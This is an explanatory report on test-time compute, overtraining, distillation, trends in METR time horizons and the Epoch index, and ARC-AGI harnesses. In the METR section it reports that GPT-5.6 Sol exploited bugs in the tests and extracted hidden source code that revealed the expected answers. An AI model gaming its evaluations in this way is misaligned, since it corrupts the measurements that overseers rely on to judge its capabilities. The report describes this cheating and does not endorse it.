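A developer who knows that users will sample a model many times can plan for this during training. Under the usual guide, the Chinchilla rule, the best model for a given amount of training compute is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Overtraining*, or training a smaller model on more text than this, gives a slightly worse model for the same training compute, but each answer takes less compute to generate.

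Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out the best model size and amount of training text when the compute budget covers repeated sampling as well as training. Using results from 106 small models, they fitted formulas that predict the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts from the model's size, its training data and k. With a fixed inference budget, halving the number of parameters doubles the number of attempts. According to the formulas, the best models are much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and are trained on far more text.

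The models that Roberts and colleagues trained support this. They tested models on LAMBADA, which requires supplying the last word of a passage. With the same training compute, the Chinchilla model had 455 million parameters and about 21 training tokens per parameter, while the overtrained one had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 tokens per parameter. The inference budget allowed roughly two attempts by the larger model and 27 by the smaller. The larger model succeeded on 27.3% of the passages and the smaller on 49.9%.

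The overtrained models won on all eight tasks, and they still won on the three tasks for which Roberts and colleagues trained them further. But every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and before that further training, none scored above 1.4% on three of the four established benchmarks. The scoring also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which favours whichever model gets more attempts. If a model is right only once in 27 attempts, this score greatly overstates its usefulness unless a good verifier can pick out the right answer.

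Companies already overtrain their models to make each answer cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size, relative to what the Chinchilla rule recommends, has been falling by about half every 15 months. If Roberts and colleagues are right, overtraining also makes these models better suited to repeated sampling.

### Turning slow answers into quick ones

Developers can also use test-time compute in training through distillation, which means training a model on answers that a slower process found. AlphaZero learns to play this way. Its network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network then trains on games played with the improved moves. The better network makes the next search stronger. Repeating this cycle takes AlphaZero from random to superhuman play without any human games.

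A language model can do something similar on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Suppose it solves a kind of programming problem in 1% of its attempts. The developer runs it until an attempt passes the tests, which takes 100 attempts on average, and adds the successful program to the training data. If training on many such programs raises the success rate on similar problems to 50%, the average falls to two attempts for everyone who uses the model later.

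Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between inference that improves the answers users get and inference inside a company's training programme. A company could use enormous amounts of inference in training without its users seeing any long reasoning. According to Ruiloba Portilla, public data can't show whether companies are running a full cycle of search and distillation, but small models and rapidly falling inference costs have made such a cycle practical.

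Distillation depends on the quality of the answers used for training. In experiments by Song and colleagues, models trained on answers filtered only by the models' own checks stopped benefiting within two or three rounds. AlphaZero avoids this problem because the rules of the game determine who won.

Even then, training may not replace all of the search. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's experiments with Hex, larger networks played better only up to about 500 rating points below perfect play, where they would win roughly one game in 19 against a perfect opponent. Getting closer required more search during the game. These were small networks playing one game, so the limit may not apply to other systems. But Hex has simple rules and unlimited practice games, which are about the best conditions distillation could have.

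A model can be trained to reproduce the solution to a new kind of problem only after a person or machine has found one. It can learn to write out a difficult proof in seconds, for example, but finding that proof may first have taken many failed attempts. Training can therefore take over much of the work on problems that resemble earlier ones, but a system that must also solve unfamiliar problems will still need compute while it works on them.

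## How much of the progress since 2024 came from more compute per task?

AI systems have improved faster since 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models. If most of the improvement came from extra compute per task, that supports the claim that general intelligence needs a lot of it. But these models were also trained in new ways, and they now take on much larger tasks, which would use more compute anyway.

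### A common scale for models

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because early models fail almost everything on the hard tests and recent ones get almost everything right on the easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, addresses this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks and jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch uses the results of models that took both an easy and a hard test to estimate how much harder one is than the other, so it can place models that took only one of them on the same scale.

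Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

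According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a rate roughly 90% higher. That pace has held. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, as Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, scored 16 points lower.

### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

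METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs to do it. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length where the curve crosses 80%.

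The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a longer horizon doesn't by itself mean that an agent used more compute. METR also doesn't count repetition as length, so it treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for a series of leading models:

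| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure an agent's limit, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

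Cheating makes the problem worse. METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

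Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons have risen from minutes to hours, but that trend is for well-specified technical work, and the latest estimates are rough.

### What changed when reasoning models arrived

Both measures began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, a month after OpenAI introduced o1. Epoch's own index accelerated in April 2024, five months too early for o1 to have caused it, though a change in trend is hard to date from only a few models.

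Epoch got the best fit by giving reasoning models and other models separate trends. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But Epoch points out that within a few months, developers used more inference compute, did more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. The trend alone can't show how much each change contributed.

Progress didn't speed up on WeirdML V2, one of the four measures that Epoch examined. The benchmark is a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The gains on the other measures may have depended on agents having more attempts and tools, or developers may not have trained their models for tests like WeirdML. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

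The scores of individual models give a better idea of what compute contributes. OpenAI offers "Pro" versions of some models, which use more compute per answer. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| | Standard version | Pro version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 |

The largest difference is 3 points, less than three months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but all four favour the Pro version.

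Taking most of the reasoning away has a much larger effect. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI built for quick replies, scored 143.6, which is 15 points below GPT-5.5 and equal to losing about a year of progress. Its score is also close to the earlier trend for non-reasoning models, which had been gaining 6 points a year. Continuing that trend from GPT-4.5 in February 2025 gives about 145 by the time Instant came out.

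The comparison is imperfect because Instant may differ from GPT-5.5 in its training as well as in how long it reasons. Still, the results suggest that some reasoning raises scores a lot and that further reasoning raises them much less.

### Splitting one model's improvement

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tried to separate the effects of training and compute by comparing a reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the model it probably came from, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

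He first plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote. On a logarithmic axis, the points formed a nearly straight line, and the older model's point fell a little below it. That gap is the improvement reinforcement learning added at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers, in some cases about 30 times as long.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
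|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had estimated that training and longer reasoning each contributed about half. They measured the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's "thinking" mode, but it still generated about twice as many tokens as the older model, a difference that Ord's method corrects for.

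On these tests, a user who limits the model to short answers loses most of the improvement, which is evidence that test-time compute matters in practice for this generation of models. Training also mattered, because reinforcement learning had taught the model to use longer reasoning. The 28 points on MATH needed both. But this evidence comes from one pair of models on three tests of mathematics and science, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the older model was the starting point.

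### Half the slope

In his other analysis, Ord examined what happens as developers keep adding reinforcement learning. He used a later version of the two graphs from o1's launch, on which OpenAI had marked the relative amounts of compute. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

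In round numbers, and only in the middle of the range, the change in the score is therefore

$$30\log_{10}(\text{inference multiplier}) + 15\log_{10}(\text{RL multiplier})$$

where RL is reinforcement learning. Because the slope for training is half as steep, matching a given increase in inference takes the square of that increase in reinforcement learning. Instead of 100 times more inference, a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ten times more reinforcement learning is worth only about three times more inference.

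OpenAI's later models roughly fit this. A graph from the launch of o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. With about 10 times as much of this training as o1, o3 could match it using a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens on two benchmarks. Ord says one would expect this if GPT-5 had 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so the GPT-5 comparison is weak support.

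The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because developers had started with so little. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that leading companies were close to that point. He concluded that most later gains from this kind of training would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

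He also estimated that matching a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate combines his factor with the exchange rate between training and inference, which is itself rough. Using the factor of 15 that Jones measured for Hex lowers the estimate to about 50,000 times, which no company could afford either.

### What the two analyses leave out

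Developers can use distillation to turn slow answers into quick ones, which is the main objection to treating longer reasoning as a permanent requirement. If o3 needs a third of o1's tokens for the same accuracy, as in Ord's own comparisons, more training has cut the test-time compute for that accuracy to about a third. Even if most of the gain at a given date comes from compute per task, the next model may need less compute to match it.

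Astra also uses shorter chains of thought and completes office work faster, so more reasoning per task can't easily explain its higher scores. These results are consistent with Ord's slopes, since Astra's gains may have come from better pretraining or a new architecture. But they are evidence against his expectation that progress would depend mainly on longer reasoning.

The other weakness is the small number of models. The training curves come only from OpenAI, because other companies keep theirs confidential. Ord argues that rival models perform about as well, so their reinforcement learning probably doesn't scale much better. But two companies could reach similar scores with different mixtures of pretraining, data and reinforcement learning, so this is only a reasonable guess.

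More recent evidence from inside one company suggests a different cause of progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out increased computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Using AI for research does take inference compute, but that compute goes toward building the next model rather than running the finished model on a customer's task.

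### The same task or a larger one?

Compute per task can rise because a system needs more of it to do the same work, or because it is doing more work.

Suppose an agent uses $2 of compute on a task that takes a person one hour, and $20 on a task that takes ten hours. Its compute per task has risen tenfold, but its compute per hour of human work hasn't changed. If another agent fails the one-hour task with $2 of compute and succeeds with $20, it has used ten times as much compute for the same work.

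Only the second agent is evidence that progress comes from more compute per task. The first shows that bigger tasks take more effort, which is equally true for people. It needs the $20 to finish the ten-hour task, but that spending may not be why it can do the task. Giving an older model the same $20 could test this. If the older model still fails, the new model's advantage comes from something other than compute per task.

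The distinction also affects how long the trend can last. An agent can keep taking on larger tasks and stay cheaper than a person if its costs grow in proportion to the size of the task, but it will eventually cost more than a person if it needs ever more compute for the same task.

METR's figures are consistent with the first explanation. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 18-fold, from 40 minutes to 12 hours. An agent working at its horizon could therefore have used 18 times as much compute per task without using more compute for each hour the task would take a human.

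METR has since tested older and newer models under the same spending limit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, a difference that a larger budget can't explain.

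METR also estimated that human contributors do about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% speed-up. It then calculated the budget at which an agent's improvement costs the same as a person's, which it calls the *expenditure horizon*. Above that budget, people were still cheaper. The horizon ranged from zero to $3,300 across the six models. The agents' gains are tiny and come from a single task, so they are better evidence that old and new models differ than of how much they differ.

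### Reasoning for longer than in training

A model trained to write up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning may or may not benefit from writing a million. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) uses the term *compute extrapolation* for performance that keeps rising when a model uses more compute per task than it did in training. The same idea applies to the number of rounds in a looped transformer or the number of agents in a group.

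A few unusually long training tasks could distort the comparison, so Tillman starts from an amount of compute, N, chosen so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use at most N each. One of the two measurements he proposes is the *ceiling*, the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves until it has used 20 times N has a ceiling of 20.

The *slope* compares the improvement beyond N with what the earlier curve predicts. If f(C) is the performance that the curve predicts for compute C, the slope is the number p for which

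$$\text{actual performance} = f(N) + p\,[f(C)-f(N)]$$

Suppose a model scores 60% at N and the curve predicts 80% at 100 times N. If the model scores 70%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 means extra compute helps as much as it did within the training range, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't help at all.

Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek-R1 probably couldn't extrapolate, and that companies began to master extrapolation only in the year before his essay. Ruiloba Portilla's finding that scores level off as models write more tokens fits this view. So does the gradual rise in the token budget at which scores peak, which would follow if developers kept training on longer reasoning. But scores can also level off because the remaining questions are too hard. Companies don't publish how much compute their training tasks used, so outsiders can't calculate N for o1 or any other closed model.

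Narrower forms of extrapolation existed earlier than Tillman's dates suggest. Snell and colleagues' revision model kept improving beyond the four rounds it was trained on, and the research version of Inkling 2 Mini kept improving up to twice its training maximum. Both ceilings are low compared with the ceilings of a thousandfold or more that Tillman considers possible.

A low ceiling would mean that extra compute helps only as far as training has prepared the model to use it. This would count against the view that current systems need only more compute to become general. With a high ceiling, a user could pay for more reasoning and get abilities the model never displayed in training. Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields where a model can recognize partial progress, such as mathematics.

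### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

How more compute helps an agent depends on whether the agent fails because of occasional mistakes that another attempt would avoid or because the task is beyond it. In another 2025 paper, Ord suggested that METR's results fit a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. This model applies LeCun's argument about compounding errors to minutes instead of tokens.

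If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

$$2^{-t/h}$$

An agent's 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Under this half-life model, the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

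METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes on the same set of tasks. A constant rate implies that the model would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, and it actually failed about 20%. Long horizons are hard to measure, but a constant failure rate would fit the 27 minutes only if the 50% horizon were about 84 minutes, less than a third of METR's estimate.

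The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose 30% of tasks at every length have a half-life of 20 minutes for this agent, and the other 70% have a half-life of 10 hours. The agent would then have a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, almost exactly what METR measured. Errors may therefore still compound at a steady rate within each task, even though no single rate fits all tasks.

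METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same failure rate per minute, six attempts at each would give all successes or all failures on only 3% to 7% of tasks, instead of about two thirds.

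With a reliable verifier, repeated attempts could help with the tasks on which GPT-5 had mixed results. They might also solve some of the tasks it always failed, since an agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt fails six times in a row about a quarter of the time. But if its chance on many of the other failed tasks is close to zero, the agent needs a better model, better tools or a different approach before more attempts are worthwhile.

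## On unfamiliar puzzles, does the gain come from the model or from its harness?

When an agent gets better at a task, the improvement may come from its model, its harness or both. The ARC-AGI tests are useful for separating the two effects because ARC Prize scores models on their own and also checks the scores of elaborate harnesses that people build around the same models. The puzzles are meant to be new to the solver, so a system shouldn't do well just by remembering answers.

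### Working out a rule from three examples

Chollet defines intelligence as how well a system picks up new skills, and he designed ARC-AGI to measure that. In the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver typically sees three example pairs, each an input grid and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver then gets two attempts to produce the output for a new input (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

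Each puzzle has its own rule, and none of the puzzles depends on language or facts about the world. The solver needs only knowledge that children usually have by age four, such as what an object is and how to count a few objects.

In an invented example, each input grid shows several blue outlines on a black background. In the matching output grid, the closed outlines are filled with yellow, and those with a gap are still empty. Most people would see the rule at once.

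ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it without training.

### Propose, run, compare, revise

ARC Prize (2025) described the *refinement loop* as the central theme of that year's progress. A refinement loop repeatedly changes a program, using feedback to bring it closer to a goal. On an ARC puzzle, the feedback comes from the example pairs, because the solver already has their answers.

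For the puzzle with the blue outlines, the loop might go like this:

1. A language model proposes a program that fills the inside of every blue rectangle with yellow.
2. The harness runs the program on the three example inputs. Two outputs are right, but the third has 12 yellow cells that should be black.
3. The harness sends this mismatch back to the model.
4. The model finds that all 12 cells are inside a rectangle with a gap. It rewrites the program to fill a black cell only if no path of black cells connects it to the edge of the grid.
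5. The new program gets all three examples right, so the harness runs it on the test input.

The examples are a good but imperfect verifier, because a program can get all three right and still be wrong. For instance, a program that filled only complete rectangles would also pass, but it would fail if the test input contained a closed circle.

### What the loop added in 2025

NVARC, the team that won ARC Prize's 2025 contest, solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. Its system trained further on the examples in each puzzle before answering. Chollet and colleagues count this as a refinement loop too, in which the program being refined is the network's weights.

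Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each built an evolutionary system, in which a language model generates many candidate solutions and the harness tests them on the puzzle's examples over several rounds. Berman's candidates are English instructions. Pang's are Python programs, and his system keeps a growing library of useful pieces. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Berman at 29.4% for $3,648 and Pang at 26.0% for $476. If those costs cover all 120 puzzles, they come to about $30 and $4 per puzzle.

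A harness by the company Poetiq allows a cleaner comparison because ARC Prize also tested the model without it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own, at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% in Poetiq's harness, at $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5.

The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points, but it cost 38 times as much to run as the model alone. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from making more attempts. To find out, someone would have to spend the same $31 per puzzle on independent attempts by the model, using each puzzle's examples only to choose among them.

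Refinement can solve some puzzles even without a capable model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program search with no neural network solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. But these scores are low, and Poetiq's much better result on ARC-AGI-2 depended on using Gemini 3 Pro in its refinement loop.

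### Did the loop move inside the model?

Poetiq didn't stay ahead for long. About two months after ARC Prize verified its 54% score, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which IntuitionLabs puts at 69–75% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Even Inkling 2 Mini, which fits on a laptop, scored 49.3%.

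ARC Prize predicted in 2025 that general refinement methods would move "behind the API", meaning companies would build them into their own systems. There is some evidence that the models already refined their own work. In one example of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 notes that its solution may break one of the puzzle's constraints and writes, "I need to re-examine the box configuration".

A loop like this in a chain of thought is less reliable than Poetiq's, because the model has to apply the rule to the grids itself instead of having a computer run a program. But unlike in most attempts at self-correction, the model has feedback, because the input includes the answers to the examples.

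The later models may also have needed less revision because their first guesses were better. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, or about 70 words, which leaves little room to propose a rule, test it and replace it. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle.

A better test would run a recent model that still has room to improve, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61.3%, in Poetiq's harness. If the harness added far fewer than 23 points, the model was probably already doing much of what the harness does. A gain close to 23 points would suggest that newer models improved for other reasons.

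Teams that have to use smaller models still rely on methods outside the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in that year's contest, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. All the winning systems can run offline, and Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test.

### Games without instructions

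ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses games instead of pairs of grids. The player sees a coloured grid, takes an action and sees what changes, but isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, in which the player has to work out how to move, what the guards do and where the patrols go.

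The test therefore requires a loop with the outside world, but the player can still save moves by thinking carefully about each result.

The score measures efficiency as well as success, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

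Models were very bad at these games at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

### What the harness keeps between moves

OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found two problems with the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

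OpenAI then ran Sol in a harness that kept its reasoning and used *compaction*, which replaces a long record with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter uses the developer's own methods for managing memory, which for OpenAI's models means retained reasoning and compaction. These are some of GPT-6 Astra's scores, with the cost of each run to the nearest $1,000:

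| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the adapter added 36 points.

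TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra led by 55 points. Sol's 38.3% with retained reasoning was also about 60 points below Astra's adapter score, although the two models played different sets of games. For these two models, the better model made more difference than the better harness.

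The adapter also made the amount of reasoning matter much less. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 27.5 points more at maximum effort than with reasoning turned off, but in the adapter the difference was about 2 points.

It isn't clear which part of the adapter helped most, because neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction. At the "none" setting, the adapter raised Astra's score by more than 60 points. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to retain, so the gain must have come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

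### Is memory a requirement?

Later models also did much better with an adapter. Most of the scores below come from Faisal, but the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results list, which appears to use adapter scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

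The three models are within 3 points of one another with adapters but as much as 31 points apart in the Standard harness. Much of the larger gap may come from how well each model chooses and writes its notes.

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. This is demanding, since the human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would probably do worse too. The adapter therefore seems closer to how people played, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

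A system that learns over hundreds of moves needs some record of what happened earlier, but the record doesn't have to be private reasoning. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for best paper in ARC Prize's 2026 contest with a system that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code.

Memory also saved compute. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. A system may therefore use some of its compute during a task to redo work it has forgotten.

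Memory alone isn't enough. In May 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenClaw, a harness with memory and tools for running code, and it scored only 5.2% on the public games.

### How far can a harness carry a weaker model?

By late July 2026, before Astra's release, ARC Prize's community leaderboard listed three independent harnesses with reported scores of 99% or more on the public games. All three used a refinement loop. One of them, Retrodict, records every frame and has the model propose rules for the game. Before the model can try a new move, its rules must reproduce everything that has happened so far. The recorded moves therefore test the rules, as the example pairs did in the earlier puzzles.

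If these scores held up on unseen games, a good harness could make up for most of the difference between Astra and earlier models. But the developers reported the scores themselves, and anyone can study the public games while building a harness. ARC Prize (2026) mentions a contest entrant who found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score, and whose best run used none of the harness's extra machinery.

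The contest gives better evidence that a harness can help a weaker model. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with a score of 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, at 5.81%. The comparison is rough because the systems may have used different models and further training, but the difference is so large that the methods around the model probably mattered a lot.

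A capable model can also build part of its own harness. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra wrote separate programs for the maze game to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what it observed. This is a refinement loop written by the model rather than a human engineer. As models get better at this, it becomes harder to tell which gains come from the model and which from the harness.

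### A verifier comes with the puzzle

ARC puzzles suit refinement unusually well because they include examples with known answers, which most work doesn't have. ARC Prize acknowledges this limit and argues that reasoning systems can reliably automate a task only if the model already has enough knowledge of the subject and the task provides feedback that a computer can check.

ARC-AGI-3 weakens this objection, because the system has to gather its own evidence. But the games are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one wrong prediction is enough to reject a rule. By contrast, a salesperson whose pitch fails once can't conclude that the pitch is bad, because the next customer may respond differently.

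### Practising for unfamiliar puzzles

A model may know a puzzle's format well even when the puzzle is new. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, such as 3 to green and 6 to magenta, even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but couldn't tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how much it had helped.

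The Decoder makes the stronger claim that AI companies now tune their systems to ARC's logic. It cites Poetiq's finding that many models do much worse on the puzzles ARC Prize holds back than on the public ones.

Holding back puzzles prevents a model from memorizing their answers, but not from practising on thousands of similar ones. NVARC's winning entry used large amounts of artificially generated training data. Under Chollet's definition, this practice counts as experience, so a score achieved with it is evidence of less intelligence than the same score achieved without it. A company could also train a model on games like the 25 public ones in ARC-AGI-3. Some of the apparent improvement in models may therefore come from more practice with this kind of test.

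### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it general intelligence

ARC Prize says AGI must learn as efficiently as people do, and Astra now outperforms people on ARC-AGI-3's measure of efficiency. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved.

It still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow scope, fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Counting actions also leaves out how much the model computes between them.

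Marcus (2026), who is more sceptical, reaches a similar conclusion in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He is impressed that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, but he expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to do best where a computer can verify the result.

The perfect score that followed in November did little to change this. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. This is only one user's opinion, but it fits ARC Prize's warning that a system can master these games without being generally intelligent. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require the solver to invent new ideas.

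## Do many agents working at once solve harder problems?

A harness can run thousands of copies of a model at once and let them exchange messages. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group like this had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Large groups can clearly finish some work sooner, but it is harder to show that they solve problems one agent couldn't solve with the same compute and more time.

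### Dividing the work and sharing the results

Repeated sampling also runs many copies of a model at once, but the copies never see one another's work. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses this difference to define a multi-agent system as one in which at least one call to the model can read what another line of work has produced.

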